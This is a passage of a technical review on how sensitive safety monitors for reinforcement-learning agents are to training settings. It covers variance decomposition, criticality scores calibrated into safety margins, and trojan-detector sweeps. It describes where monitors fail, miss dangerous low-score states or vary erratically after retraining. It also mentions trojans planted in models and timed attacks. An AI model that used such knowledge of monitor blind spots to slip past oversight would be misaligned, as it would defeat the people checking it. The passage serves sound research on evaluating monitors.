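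Each variant normalises some quantity inside the algorithm, a step that many practitioners expect to make tuning easier. Three of them rescale the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. All three raised both performance and sensitivity. Standardising the advantages within each small batch of data raised performance more than it raised sensitivity. Dividing them by the spread between high and low returns, with or without a lower limit on that spread, raised sensitivity more than performance. Compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly. The two variants that normalise the agent's observations made little difference. None of the six both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Because advantage normalisation raised sensitivity, some of its performance gain depends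 on tuning for each task.

Variants with similar sensitivity can differ in dimensionality. The two that divide by the spread of returns have similar performance and sensitivity, but the one with a lower bound performs better when a user can tune only a few hyperparameters. For both, the best hyperparameter to tune first is the critic's learning rate, whereas for plain PPO it is the parameter that mixes rewards with estimates.

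These results hold for five fairly similar tasks. Leaving out any one task mostly preserved the comparison with plain PPO, but Adkins and colleagues warn that a different set of environments or a finer grid would change the numbers. Someone could even make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting works. Evidence from a wider range of tasks supports this caution. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets. They found that the importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets, and that tuning changed which algorithms performed best.

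Φ also does not measure how far results move when a setting changes and nobody retunes, which the user of a monitor needs to know. It measures only what a user gains by retuning, so it is zero whenever the same setting is best in every environment, even if the other 624 settings fail completely.

### Variation between runs

In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two meanings of sensitivity and study the one that concerns small changes within a single environment. They ran more than 33,000 experiments on a simulator built from data from a water treatment plant in Alberta. The agent chooses three parameters of a conventional controller, which then regulates a pump for 55 simulated seconds, and the reward depends on how closely the water flow follows its target. They measured variation between runs with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation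 of the reward across ten seeds divided by the absolute value of its mean.

Shah and colleagues found that this variation was smaller with a larger critic (two hidden layers of 256 units rather than 64) at every learning rate and for every type of policy they tried. They attribute the variation to the critic's errors, which the policy inherits at each update, so some runs succeed and others fail. Their training method probably matters here, because before each policy update they kept training the critic until its error on a batch fell below 0.001 or it had received 100 updates, which gave the larger network the chance to become more accurate. With one critic update per step and ten policy updates, the variation for one common type of policy was about 11 times as high as with their adaptive method.

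This is encouraging for a criticality monitor, which uses the critic's Q-values, because a critic accurate enough to make rewards consistent may well make criticality more consistent too. However, Shah and colleagues measured only the reward, and their task has no changing state, so it has no critical states to distinguish from ordinary ones. The coefficient of variation would also be awkward for an indicator that stays close to zero in safe cases, since dividing by a tiny mean makes harmless scatter look large.

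Runs with the same setting vary mainly because networks start from different random weights and each agent then learns from different experience, partly because of its own earlier actions (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*). One run per setting is not enough to separate these effects from the effect of the setting, yet many studies rely on one. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security and found that 44 wholly or partly neglected the variation between runs, and 45 omitted some or all of the hyperparameters.

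McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs per setting, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. In their test of an agent defending a simulated computer network, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and ran each setting 20 times. Changing the learning rate or the discount factor alone drastically altered final performance. A single lucky run could also have misled them. After 500,000 steps, a run at the upper end of the confidence interval for the alternative learning rate would have made that setting look second best of the four, although the setting's average was much lower.

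### From one setting to several

The simplest tool is a sensitivity curve. An experimenter varies one hyperparameter, keeps the others fixed, and plots the result. The curve is often a U or an inverted U, with the best value in the middle. It is easy to read and shows whether raising or lowering the hyperparameter makes the result worse. But it only describes behaviour near the fixed values of the other hyperparameters.

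Suppose a monitor's learning rate and window length can each take two values, and its false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold are as follows.

| | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 1% | 1% |
| High learning rate | 1% | 9% |

An engineer might start with the low learning rate and the short window, then change one setting at a time. The false-alert rate is 1 percent in all three tests, so the engineer concludes that neither setting matters. If someone later changes both, the monitor gives 891 false alerts in 9,900 safe situations instead of the 99 the engineer expected.

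A design that varies the settings together can find this corner. A grid tests every combination, but the number of combinations multiplies with each new hyperparameter. Five values of four hyperparameters make 625 combinations, and five values of ten make almost ten million. A random design draws a new value of every hyperparameter for each run, so the experimenter can choose the number of runs. It may miss a small harmful region if few runs fall into it.

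Variance decomposition then divides the variation in the results among the settings. *PED-ANOVA* (2023) describes the calculation for a single hyperparameter, which starts from the mean of all results. In the table that is 3 percent. The next step is the marginal mean, the average result for one value of the hyperparameter over all values of the others. It is 1 percent for the low learning rate and 5 percent for the high one. Each lies 2 points from the overall mean, so the variance due to the learning rate alone is 2², or 4. The window length also gives 4. The total variance is

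(2² + 2² + 2² + 6²) / 4 = 12.

The separate effects of the two settings account for 8 of the total variance of 12. The remaining 4 comes from their interaction, because the effect of one setting depends on the other. Each setting therefore accounts for a third of the variance, and so does the interaction, but the engineer's one-at-a-time tests found no effect from either setting.

Sobol indices express the same idea as ratios. For an output Y and a setting X_i, the first-order index and the total index are

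S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[Y | all settings except X_i]) / Var(Y).

The first-order index measures only the setting's own effect, which is 1/3 here. The total index adds every interaction that involves the setting, which makes it 2/3. The two total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. A setting is safe to ignore within the range tested if its total index is near zero. A first-order index near zero is not enough, because the setting may still affect the indicator in combination with another.

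To estimate the indices, an experimenter draws two independent random lists of configurations, A and B. *Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters Using Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) describes building a further list for each setting by copying B and replacing only that setting's values with those from A. Configurations paired from B and the new list differ only in that setting, so the experimenter can estimate its total effect from the differences between their results. Pairs from A and the new list share only that setting, and the correlation between their results is used to estimate its effect alone. With k settings and N configurations per list, this takes N(k + 2) evaluations. Four settings and lists of 1,000 would require 6,000 training runs, even with a single seed.

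Functional ANOVA reduces the computation needed by fitting a second model, usually a random forest, to whatever runs are available and decomposing the variance of that model's predictions. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) calls it a standard tool for analysing hyperparameter searches. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the second model fits. If few of the runs come from the harmful region of the hyperparameter space, a random forest could smooth that region away.

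The shares also depend on how often each value occurs. The calculation above treats all four combinations of values as equally likely. With the same table, if each setting took its second value only 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, the learning rate and the window length would each account for 9 percent of the variance and their interaction for 82 percent. The shares also don't show which value is harmful. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) criticises functional ANOVA for attributing variance without guiding the choice of values, so it makes sense to report the average results next to the shares.

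Noise is a more serious problem. If all four corners have the same true false-alarm rate and differ only because each used a different seed, the decomposition will, on average, produce the same split, with a third of the variation assigned to each setting and a third to their interaction. This mistake cannot be detected with one run per corner, but it can be with repeated runs using different seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point and each corner has five runs, the average for a corner has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and a difference of 8 points is clearly real. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the standard error is 2.7 points and the evidence is much weaker.

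### When the output is an indicator

Neither Adkins and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues discuss monitors, so applying their methods to one is an extrapolation. Much of the approach carries over unchanged, because the grid, the repeated seeds and the variance decomposition work for any number that a trained system produces. For a monitor, that number has to be the indicator's value instead of the reward. Reward is a poor substitute because, under different exploration schedules, agents with similar rewards produced different criticality values.

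Normalisation can also hide a change in the indicator's scale, which is one of the failures to look for when a monitor has a fixed threshold. If each configuration's indicator values are rescaled separately, two configurations that raise very different numbers of alerts could look identical. Adkins and colleagues use the same two percentiles for every configuration in an environment, which keeps such a change visible.

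In a better procedure, the engineer sets the threshold on the calibration set of a reference configuration, then keeps that threshold for every other configuration and seed. All versions score the same test cases. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this means saving a set of states in advance, because agents with different policies visit different states.

The most direct outputs are the realised false-alarm and detection rates at that fixed threshold. It is better to decompose the variance of these rates than the variance of the average indicator value. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a hyperparameter change that moves safe cases from 0.1 to 0.4 causes no false alarms, while one that moves them from 0.49 to 0.51 turns all of them into false alarms. The detection rate needs particular care because dangerous cases are scarce. With 50 of them, a detection rate of 90 percent has a standard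 error of about 4 percentage points.

Two configurations can have the same error rates but raise alerts on different cases, so the engineer should also measure the share of cases whose alert status changes between them. Suppose each configuration raises an alert for 10 of 1,000 safe cases. Both have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but if the two sets of ten don't overlap, the alert status changes for 20 cases. Someone who had learned to recognise the first ten false alarms would face ten new ones after retraining with the second configuration. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (2025) examines this kind of change for classifiers in general and describes the effect of hyperparameters on it as largely overlooked.

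Models trained with the same hyperparameters but different seeds also produce flips, and their flip rate gives a baseline. If 3 percent of alerts flip between seeds and 3.5 percent between learning rates, the learning rate adds little. The flip rate also depends on the test cases. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured flips between models trained on different samples of the same data. On one dataset, the standard method's flip rate differed by up to 5.6 percentage points depending on which examples were in the test set. The difference between methods on the same test set varied less, by at most 3.9 points. Bagging, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and combines them, reduced flips for every test set. Ensembles whose models differed only in random initialisation did not reduce flips consistently.

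Rank agreement helps show whether a new threshold can make up for a change in settings. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the share of pairs of cases that two configurations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If tau is 1, resetting the threshold to flag the same number of cases restores the same alerts. If tau is low, the two configurations rank the cases' danger differently, and a new threshold can restore the false-alarm rate but not the old alerts. Tau over all cases can be high even when the alerts differ, because most pairs consist of two ordinary cases far below the threshold. A useful second check is how many cases are in the highest-scoring 1 percent under both configurations.

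### Detectors that researchers have tested this way

Parts of this procedure have precedents. In industrial inspection, *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves* (2016) calculated Sobol indices with the probability of detecting a defect of a given size as the output. *A Kernel-Based Approach for Accurate Steady-State Detection in Performance Time Series* (2025) calculated Sobol indices for a detector that decides when a program's speed has settled. Two thresholds and two window lengths had total indices between 0.20 and 0.39, and another window length had 0.01. The five indices add up to about 1.2, so the settings interact, and tuning them one at a time could mislead. The calculation would be the same for a method that monitors a learned model for danger, though neither of these does.

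Detectors of unusual data are closer to safety monitors. *MacrOData* (2026) compared many of them and found that those based on deep networks were generally more sensitive to their hyperparameters than simpler ones. It tried only five random configurations per method and argues that trying more would reveal greater sensitivity. More configurations would widen the gap between the best and worst results, but not necessarily the interquartile range, which is what the paper plots. Researchers have also studied how monitors for image classifiers behave across neighbouring training settings.

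The most relevant test concerns trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model to be activated by a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US research programme in which teams built detectors that score how likely a model is to contain a trojan. The researchers first tried Sobol indices on the scores of two strong detectors. They considered sampling sufficient when the confidence interval was no wider than about 10 percent of the estimate, but at feasible sample sizes the intervals were almost always wider. A related method based on Fourier analysis often needed fewer samples but could still require too much computation, so they turned to simple plots of how widely the scores varied.

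They then took a detector that had ranked third in a competition, with an AUROC of 0.987, and retrained it with 128 values of one hyperparameter, a learning rate, keeping the other five at the values its developers suggested. They ran each version on 119 models. Of the 15,232 verdicts, 1,559 were wrong at a threshold of 0.5. The false-alarm rate was 9.4 percent (707 of 7,552 verdicts on clean models), and the miss rate was 11.1 percent (852 of 7,680 verdicts on trojaned models). Errors occurred across most of the range of learning rates, with some sign that high values led to more misses. The researchers called the behaviour potentially erratic.

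This is a rare measurement of realised error rates at a fixed threshold under retraining. It doesn't give the share of flipped alerts, because "flipping" here means any wrong verdict. A model that all 128 versions misjudged would count 128 times without its verdict changing. The sweep also varied one hyperparameter at a time, so it could not have found a harmful combination like the one in the table above. If errors appear at almost any learning rate, the cause may be the randomness of retraining or a few difficult models. Running several seeds at the same learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

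The choice of performance measure also affected which version of a detector looked best. In one round of the competition, a team submitted a version whose scores could only be 0 or 0.92. It had an AUROC of 0.958 and the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147 (cross-entropy rewards well-calibrated probabilities, and lower is better). Another version from the same team, with more varied scores, had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but the round's highest AUROC, 0.992. A sensitivity study that recorded only one of these measures could have favoured either version, depending on which measure it used.

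## Calibrating a criticality score against simulated mistakes

A sweep over settings shows how much an indicator varies, but not which of its values is right. For criticality, a simulator can provide an independent measurement: the agent is placed in a state, made to act at random for a few steps, and then allowed to continue normally, and the loss in reward is recorded. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) proposed calibrating easily computed criticality scores against these losses, and the longer 2024 paper by Grushin and colleagues gives the full method. The resulting safety margin is the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a tolerance that the user chooses.

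### The cost of random actions

Let R be the total discounted reward from step t onwards, and π the agent's policy. The perturbed policy π′(t, n) is the same as π, except that it draws each of the n actions starting at step t uniformly at random. The true criticality is

c(t, n) = E[R under π] − E[R under π′(t, n)].

The result is in units of reward, so a user who knows what a point is worth can interpret it. For n = 1, it corresponds to the largest Q-value minus the average Q-value, but it is measured by playing the game, so errors in the network's estimates don't affect it directly.

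An exact calculation is usually infeasible because there are too many action sequences. For example, an agent with six actions has 2.8 trillion possible sequences of 16 actions. The first of the method's two algorithms therefore estimates the average from a sample. It plays an episode up to step t, saves the simulator's state, and records the reward that the unperturbed agent earns from then on. It then returns to the saved state many times, using new random actions at the n steps each time, and subtracts the average reward of these trials from the unperturbed reward.

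The number of trials depends on how much the losses vary. After each trial, the algorithm computes the sampling error at 95 percent confidence, which is about 2s/√N for N trials whose losses have a standard deviation of s. It stops once it has run at least ten trials and this error is at most 0.2. If s is 1, it needs about 100 trials.

This rule can fail when losses are rare and large. Suppose one random sequence in twenty loses 20 points and the others lose none. The true criticality is 1, but there is a 60 percent chance that none of the first ten trials includes the loss. If so, their standard deviation is zero, and the algorithm stops and records a criticality of 0. In Pong a point is worth 1, which limits the error. A system with rare, severe accidents would need a much higher minimum number of trials.

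### How long each trial must run

Playing every trial to the end of the episode would take too long, so the algorithm counts rewards for only h steps. To choose h, Grushin and colleagues assume that the expected loss per step, δ, is the same at every step. The total discounted loss is then

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ),

and the part that falls after the first h steps is δγ^h/(1 − γ). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the loss that the trial misses, which is γ^h. For this share to be at most ε, the trial must run for

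h = ln ε / ln γ steps, rounded up.

| Discount factor γ | Steps needed for a 1 percent error | Share of the loss missed by a 459-step trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 63% |

The Atari experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so their trials ran for 459 steps. If a team retrained its agent with a discount factor of 0.999 but forgot to change the trial length, it would miss 63 percent of the expected loss (last column), and its safety margins would be too large.

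Losses are rarely constant over time. If a mistake loses a point within a few dozen steps and nothing afterwards, the real error is smaller than the formula suggests, but a trial can miss a late loss entirely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 100 points after 500 steps has a discounted value of 0.66, and a 459-step trial records none of it. Grushin and colleagues point out that a longer horizon makes the discounted value of anything beyond it arbitrarily small. They also considered measuring undiscounted reward, but thought it unfair to judge an agent by a quantity it was not trained to maximise. This is a reasonable defence for studying agents, but a weaker one for a safety monitor, because an accident still matters if it happens 500 steps later.

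### Pairing a cheap score with the measured cost

A deployed monitor can't simulate hundreds of futures at every step, so it relies on proxy criticality, a score it can compute immediately from what the agent has observed so far. Grushin and colleagues adapted the score that Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks, and applied it to agents trained with two algorithms. APE-X trains a deep Q-network on experience from many copies of the game, and its proxy is the largest Q-value minus the smallest. A3C trains a network that outputs action probabilities, and its proxy is the largest log-probability minus the smallest.

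The logarithm keeps the A3C score informative when the policy is confident. If the best action has a probability of 0.999, lowering the worst action's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the plain difference only from 0.998 to 0.999, but doubles the difference in log-probability from 6.9 to 13.8.

The second algorithm collects pairs of proxy and true criticality. It plays an episode to the end, records the proxy at every step, selects one step, and measures the true criticality there for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Grushin and colleagues ran it for 1,000 episodes for each combination of game and training algorithm. Each episode produced one data tuple, with one proxy value and six measured losses.

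In half of the episodes, the algorithm selects a step at random. In the other half, it selects the step whose proxy value is farthest from all the values it has already selected. If those values are 1, 4 and 9, and a new episode offers steps with 4.5 and 6.5, it selects the step with 6.5. Random selection reflects ordinary play, where most scores are low, so it yields few examples of high scores. Spreading the selection across the range adds more of them, but on its own it would include too few low-score states to find the occasional one where mistakes are very harmful. Earlier tests of criticality scores mostly perturbed the highest-scoring steps, so they could not find such states.

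### From pairs to a safety margin

For each n, the method fits a kernel density estimate, a smooth surface, to the 1,000 pairs. It centers a small Gaussian on each pair, with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the measured loss on the vertical axis, and sums the Gaussians on a 200 by 200 grid. It then rescales each column to sum to 1, so that the column estimates the distribution of losses among states with that proxy value. The column's 95th percentile is the bound b(p, n) for proxy value p and n random actions.

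The bound should not fall as the score rises, but noise or a poor proxy can make it fall. Where it does, the method raises the curve to its previous level. This correction can only increase a bound, so it can only shrink the margins or leave them unchanged. The safety margin for tolerance ζ is the largest tested n such that the bounds for n and every smaller tested n are at most ζ. If the bound for even one random action exceeds ζ, the margin is 0.

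Suppose the bounds at two scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound at score 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Bound at score 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

For example, an agent might have a score of 6 and the user might tolerate an expected loss of 1 point. If the bounds on expected loss are below 1 for one, two and four actions but above 1 for eight, the margin is 4. At a score of 3, the margin would be 8. With a tolerance of 0.5, the margin would be 1 at a score of 6 and 4 at a score of 3. An engineer could have the monitor call an operator whenever the margin is smaller than the number of steps the operator needs to take over.

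At a given score, about 95 percent of states should have an expected loss within the tolerance. The loss in any one run can still be far larger, because the expected loss is an average over all the random sequences.

Because the correction for dips keeps the bounds from falling as the score rises, the margin never increases with the score. Safety margins therefore rank states in the same order as the raw proxy, apart from ties. The calibration gives the score a meaningful unit and makes it easier to choose a threshold, but it can't improve the AUROC.

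### The calibration's own settings

The bounds depend on the width of the Gaussian hills, called the bandwidth. Grushin and colleagues set it with Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the data by M^(−1/6) for M tuples. If the hills are wide along the horizontal axis, high-score states can raise the bounds at lower scores, which usually makes margins too small. If they are narrow, each percentile depends on only a few states, which makes the curve jumpy.

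The vertical bandwidth should be at least as large as the error in the measured losses. An error of 0.2 at 95 percent confidence corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.102, and the smallest vertical bandwidth in the experiments was 0.103. Even if no state at a given score lost anything, smoothing with that bandwidth would put the 95th percentile of loss at 1.645 × 0.103, or 0.17, so a user with a tolerance of 0.1 would get a margin of 0 everywhere.

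More episodes make the percentiles more accurate, but each percentile depends only on states with similar scores. Grushin and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 tuples, about 35 to 51 states effectively support each percentile. With so few states, the true coverage could fall 8 to 10 percentage points short of the intended 95 percent. They describe these error bounds as very rough and rely more on a direct test.

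They also state that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, M. That is true for a fixed bandwidth, but Scott's rule narrows the bandwidth as data accumulate. The number of states used to estimate each percentile therefore grows only as M^(5/6), and the error shrinks as M^(−5/12). Halving the error would take about 5.3 times as many episodes instead of 4. Collecting the data for all four combinations took about a week on one desktop computer with a graphics card, so this is practical for Atari games but could be a serious burden for a detailed driving simulator.

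Gaps between the tested values of n can make the reported margin too small or too large. If the method tests 1, 2 and 4 actions, and three would be acceptable but four would not, it reports a margin of 2 instead of 3. Overestimating the margin is more dangerous. If three actions exceed the tolerance but four do not, the method reports 4 although the correct margin is 2.

More random actions sometimes did less harm to the APE-X agent in Pong. Its bound for 32 random actions was almost always lower than its bound for 16. After a run of random actions, the agent sometimes failed to recover and lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 actions than after 32. As a result, the agent almost never received a margin of 16. Testing every number from 1 to 32 would remove the gaps but require 32 sets of trials per state instead of six.

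Before computing the surface, Grushin and colleagues removed the 5 percent of tuples with the highest proxy values because these were too sparse to give reliable percentiles. Most came from the episodes used to spread the selection across the range, so such scores are rare in ordinary play. But the table therefore has no entries for the highest scores, which should worry an operator most. Reusing the last column for them would be risky, since their true bounds are probably higher. The safest rule would be to assign a margin of 0 to any score above the table's range.

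### How well the bounds held

Grushin and colleagues tested the bounds by computing them from 800 tuples, or 760 after removing the highest scores, and checking them on the other 200. The table shows the share of test states whose measured loss was within the bound, for which the target is 95 percent.

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, APE-X | 96.0% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
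| Pong, A3C | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Beamrider, APE-X | 94.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Beamrider, A3C | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

The paper reports these results as percentile errors, the target minus the observed share, which range from −0.05 to +0.02. With 200 test states, a share of 95 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so even the lowest share, 93 percent, could be due to chance. But the bounds for the A3C agent in Pong were too cautious for every n, and Grushin and colleagues suspect a poorly tuned bandwidth.

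This is good evidence that the bounds hold on average for the agent that produced them. The test pools all scores, so the bounds may still be too low at some scores and too high at others. The experiments also include only one trained agent per combination, so they don't show whether a table made for one seed would work for another. Q-values vary so much between seeds and exploration schedules that reusing a table after retraining would be unwise.

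If the team does rebuild the table, the fading criticality that Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues observed becomes less dangerous. Suppose an agent's proxy has dropped in states where a wrong move is still fatal. The simulated trials would record large losses at low scores, and if such states were common enough, the bounds for those scores would rise. The margins would then shrink for every state with those scores, so the monitor would be overcautious rather than fail to flag the dangerous states.

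### When low scores hide dangerous states

The Pong results show that a skilled agent can have a poor proxy. The A3C agent won by 20 to 21 points, where 21 is the maximum, yet its proxy values between 4 and 8 seemed to understate the importance of the situations they scored. Such false negatives, low scores in states where mistakes do serious harm, affect the margins differently depending on how common they are.

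Suppose that, at some low score, 6 percent of states would lose 3 points after four random actions and the rest would lose nothing. Ignoring the smoothing, the 95th percentile of the loss is then 3. With a tolerance of 1, every state with that score gets a margin of at most 2, even though 94 percent of them are harmless. If only 4 percent of the states were dangerous, the 95th percentile would be 0, the margin could be 4 or more, and the monitor would miss the dangerous states.

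A monitor with a confidence level of 95 percent can therefore detect fewer than 95 percent of dangerous states. Most states in ordinary play have low scores, so even a small share of them can be a large number. If 9,500 of 10,000 states have low scores and 4 percent of these are dangerous, the monitor misses 380 dangerous states, which may be more than the number of dangerous states among the 500 with high scores.

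The 2023 paper suggests that users worried about false negatives could raise the confidence level to 99 percent. This would take far more data, because with only about 40 states to estimate each percentile, the 99th would depend mostly on the shape of the Gaussian hills. False positives, which are high scores in harmless states, have little effect on the bounds because the 95th percentile depends on the largest losses. They do cause spurious alerts, but Grushin and colleagues expect these to be a minor problem because high scores are rare.

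### Warnings before a loss in Beamrider

In Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and loses when enemies destroy it. Grushin and colleagues played 100 episodes with each agent and looked up the safety margins from shortly before enemies destroyed the ship.

| Tolerance | Algorithm | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
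| 0.5 | A3C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were already well below average four steps before the loss, while the APE-X agent's stayed close to average until the last two steps. Four steps in an Atari game probably take well under a second, so a human could hardly use either warning. A slower system, such as a delivery ship, might leave enough time.

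Just before the loss, the value of the proxy itself was among the top 5 percent of all its values in 47 percent of cases for A3C and 22 percent for APE-X. From the A3C figure, Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent about half of the losses.

If we treat 5 percent as the false-alarm rate, an alert is about 9 times as likely just before a loss as at an ordinary step for A3C, and about 4 times as likely for APE-X. That is a useful signal, but losses are rare. In a 2,000-step episode with one loss, the monitor would flag 100 steps on average, and in more than half of such episodes it would not flag the step before the loss.

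No one tested whether intervening at those steps would have saved the ship, either. Two papers on language-model agents show why such a test matters. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compared intervening when a failure score was high with a controller that used more information about the run. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text form, where the intervention was a handover to an expert, the richer controller cut regret (the shortfall from the best possible decisions) from 0.506 to 0.110. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark where the model checked its own work, the improvement was only 0.019, which could be chance. A failure score is therefore an incomplete guide to whether intervening would help. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) branched an agent's software environment, forced each permitted intervention and scored the results. Continuous intervention lowered the benchmark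 score, and average results improved only with a rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices.

### The simulator, the errors and the policy

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but Grushin and colleagues offer ways to relax this requirement. If the environment is random, one can average the unperturbed reward over many runs as well. If the simulator is deterministic but cannot save a state mid-episode, one can replay all the actions from the start. The method doesn't work if the simulator is random and can't save states. Grushin and colleagues leave open how accurate the margins remain when an agent moves from the simulator to the real world.

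*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether criticality scores learned in simulation match those learned on a physical robot. It defines the criticality of a state as the largest increase in failure that a small error in the robot's action can cause. To estimate this, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues train a second network, the adversary, to add small disturbances to the robot's actions, along with a critic that predicts failure. For a cube-stacking task, they trained the adversary once on a physical robot and once in a simulated reconstruction. The two sets of scores correlated, and both peaked around grasping and placing the cube. Training on the physical robot took only 50 attempts, so a simulator may not be necessary where failures do little damage.

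Grushin and colleagues simulated mistakes with random actions rather than the actions the agent considers worst, because the agent may be wrong about which actions are bad. If its supposedly worst action is harmless, replacing the best action with it would understate the danger. This is a good argument against trusting the agent's own ranking, but it doesn't show that random actions resemble real errors.

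Ciftci and colleagues found that random errors can almost completely fail to reveal critical states. In the simulated cube-stacking task, they disturbed 5 percent of the steps. Adversarial disturbances lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points at the highest-scoring steps and by 6 points at randomly chosen steps. Random noise with the same maximum size lowered it by only 1 point, even at the highest-scoring steps. Noise at every step, however, cut the success rate from 72 to 24 percent.

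Random errors may therefore understate danger for robots, whose actions are continuous and which fail only if an error is in a particular direction. The problem should be smaller in Atari games, where a random choice from a handful of actions is often the worst one. A long run of random actions also does harm in situations where a single random action does not. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, while 16 random actions had a noticeable effect even when it was 1.

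A criticality score that relies on a trained adversary can depend on how long the adversary was trained and how large its disturbances can be. Ciftci and colleagues tested the adversary and critic from halfway through training. In three of four tasks, disturbances at high-scoring steps did no more damage than disturbances at random steps. In the fourth, hammering a nail, the halfway version worked as well as the final one. They also had to choose the maximum size of a disturbance, because no state looks critical if it is too small and every state does if it is too large.

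A third objection is that the true criticality can be low or negative when a bad policy puts the agent in danger, which is when an operator should step in. If the agent is about to steer into an enemy, for example, random actions can hardly make things worse and may even save it. Measuring the loss relative to a perfect policy would solve this, but Grushin and colleagues reject that definition as impractical because such a policy may be impossible to find.

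Grushin and colleagues reply that the proxy should still be high in these states because it reflects what the network learned from many similar situations, in most of which the choice of action did matter. The low margins before losses in Beamrider only partly support this, because 53 percent of the A3C agent's losses and 78 percent of the APE-X agent's came without a top-5-percent score. The calibration data also exclude the last 32 steps of every episode, so they contain no states from just before the end of a game. Grushin and colleagues list a better definition of true criticality as future work.

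### Checking disagreement scores against rollouts

Another way to make the errors realistic is to draw them from the agent's own policy. *DiVeR*, a 2026 method that estimates criticality from the spread of a robot policy's sampled actions, includes a check of this kind. It computes its score without a simulator, by having the policy propose 32 candidate actions and taking the average variance of the network's internal representations of them.

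For the check, *DiVeR* used 500 saved states from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The researchers estimated each candidate action's probability of success by restarting the simulator from the saved state, executing the action, and letting the policy continue. They defined the reference criticality as the success probability of the best candidate minus the average over all candidates. This has the same form as the largest Q-value minus the average, but it uses measured success instead of learned values and compares only plausible actions.

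The rank correlation between the score and the reference was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With 500 states, this correlation is far too strong to be chance, but the score and the reference still order many states differently. Noise in the reference may explain some of the mismatch. If 32 candidates all had a true success probability of 50 percent and the researchers ran each ten times, the best would appear to succeed about 80 percent of the time by luck, and the reference criticality would be about 0.3 instead of 0.

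*CARL* made a similar comparison for language models that search the web to answer questions. The researchers resampled the agent's action at 294 states from 70 tasks and measured how much the final reward varied. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward, while in about 10 percent the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4. The difference in entropy between critical and other states had an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71.

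Both methods use their scores to focus training on critical states, a use that tolerates many ranking errors. DiVeR's verifier is a small network that chooses among candidate actions. Weighting its training by criticality score raised the robot's success rate from 50.6 percent with equal weights to 54.7 percent. A monitor would need a threshold and an error rate, and a correlation provides neither. The 500 pairs of scores and measured outcomes could serve as a first calibration set for a percentile curve like the one Grushin and colleagues compute.

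Such a curve would apply only to the settings used to compute the score. Changing the number of candidates in the criticality estimate from 32 made little difference, with the robot succeeding 52.8 percent of the time with 4 candidates and 55.0 percent with 64. The network layer mattered much more. Representations from the last layer gave a success rate of 54.7 percent, while those from a middle layer gave 44.1 percent, barely above the 43.1 percent without a verifier. The researchers changed the layer for the criticality score and the verifier together, so either could have caused the drop. Repeating the comparison at the 500 saved states with each layer would show how much of the drop came from the score.

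## Monitors for image classifiers and their training settings

A monitor for an image classifier estimates whether the current label can be trusted. It rejects the label if the classifier seems uncertain or if the image is far from the training data, and the system then does something safer, such as stopping a car or asking a person. Criticality can't be measured by making the classifier act at random, because it only labels single images and takes no actions. Researchers can easily check these monitors with labelled test images, so they have tested them on many more trained networks than they have tested criticality scores on.

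### How the monitors compute uncertainty

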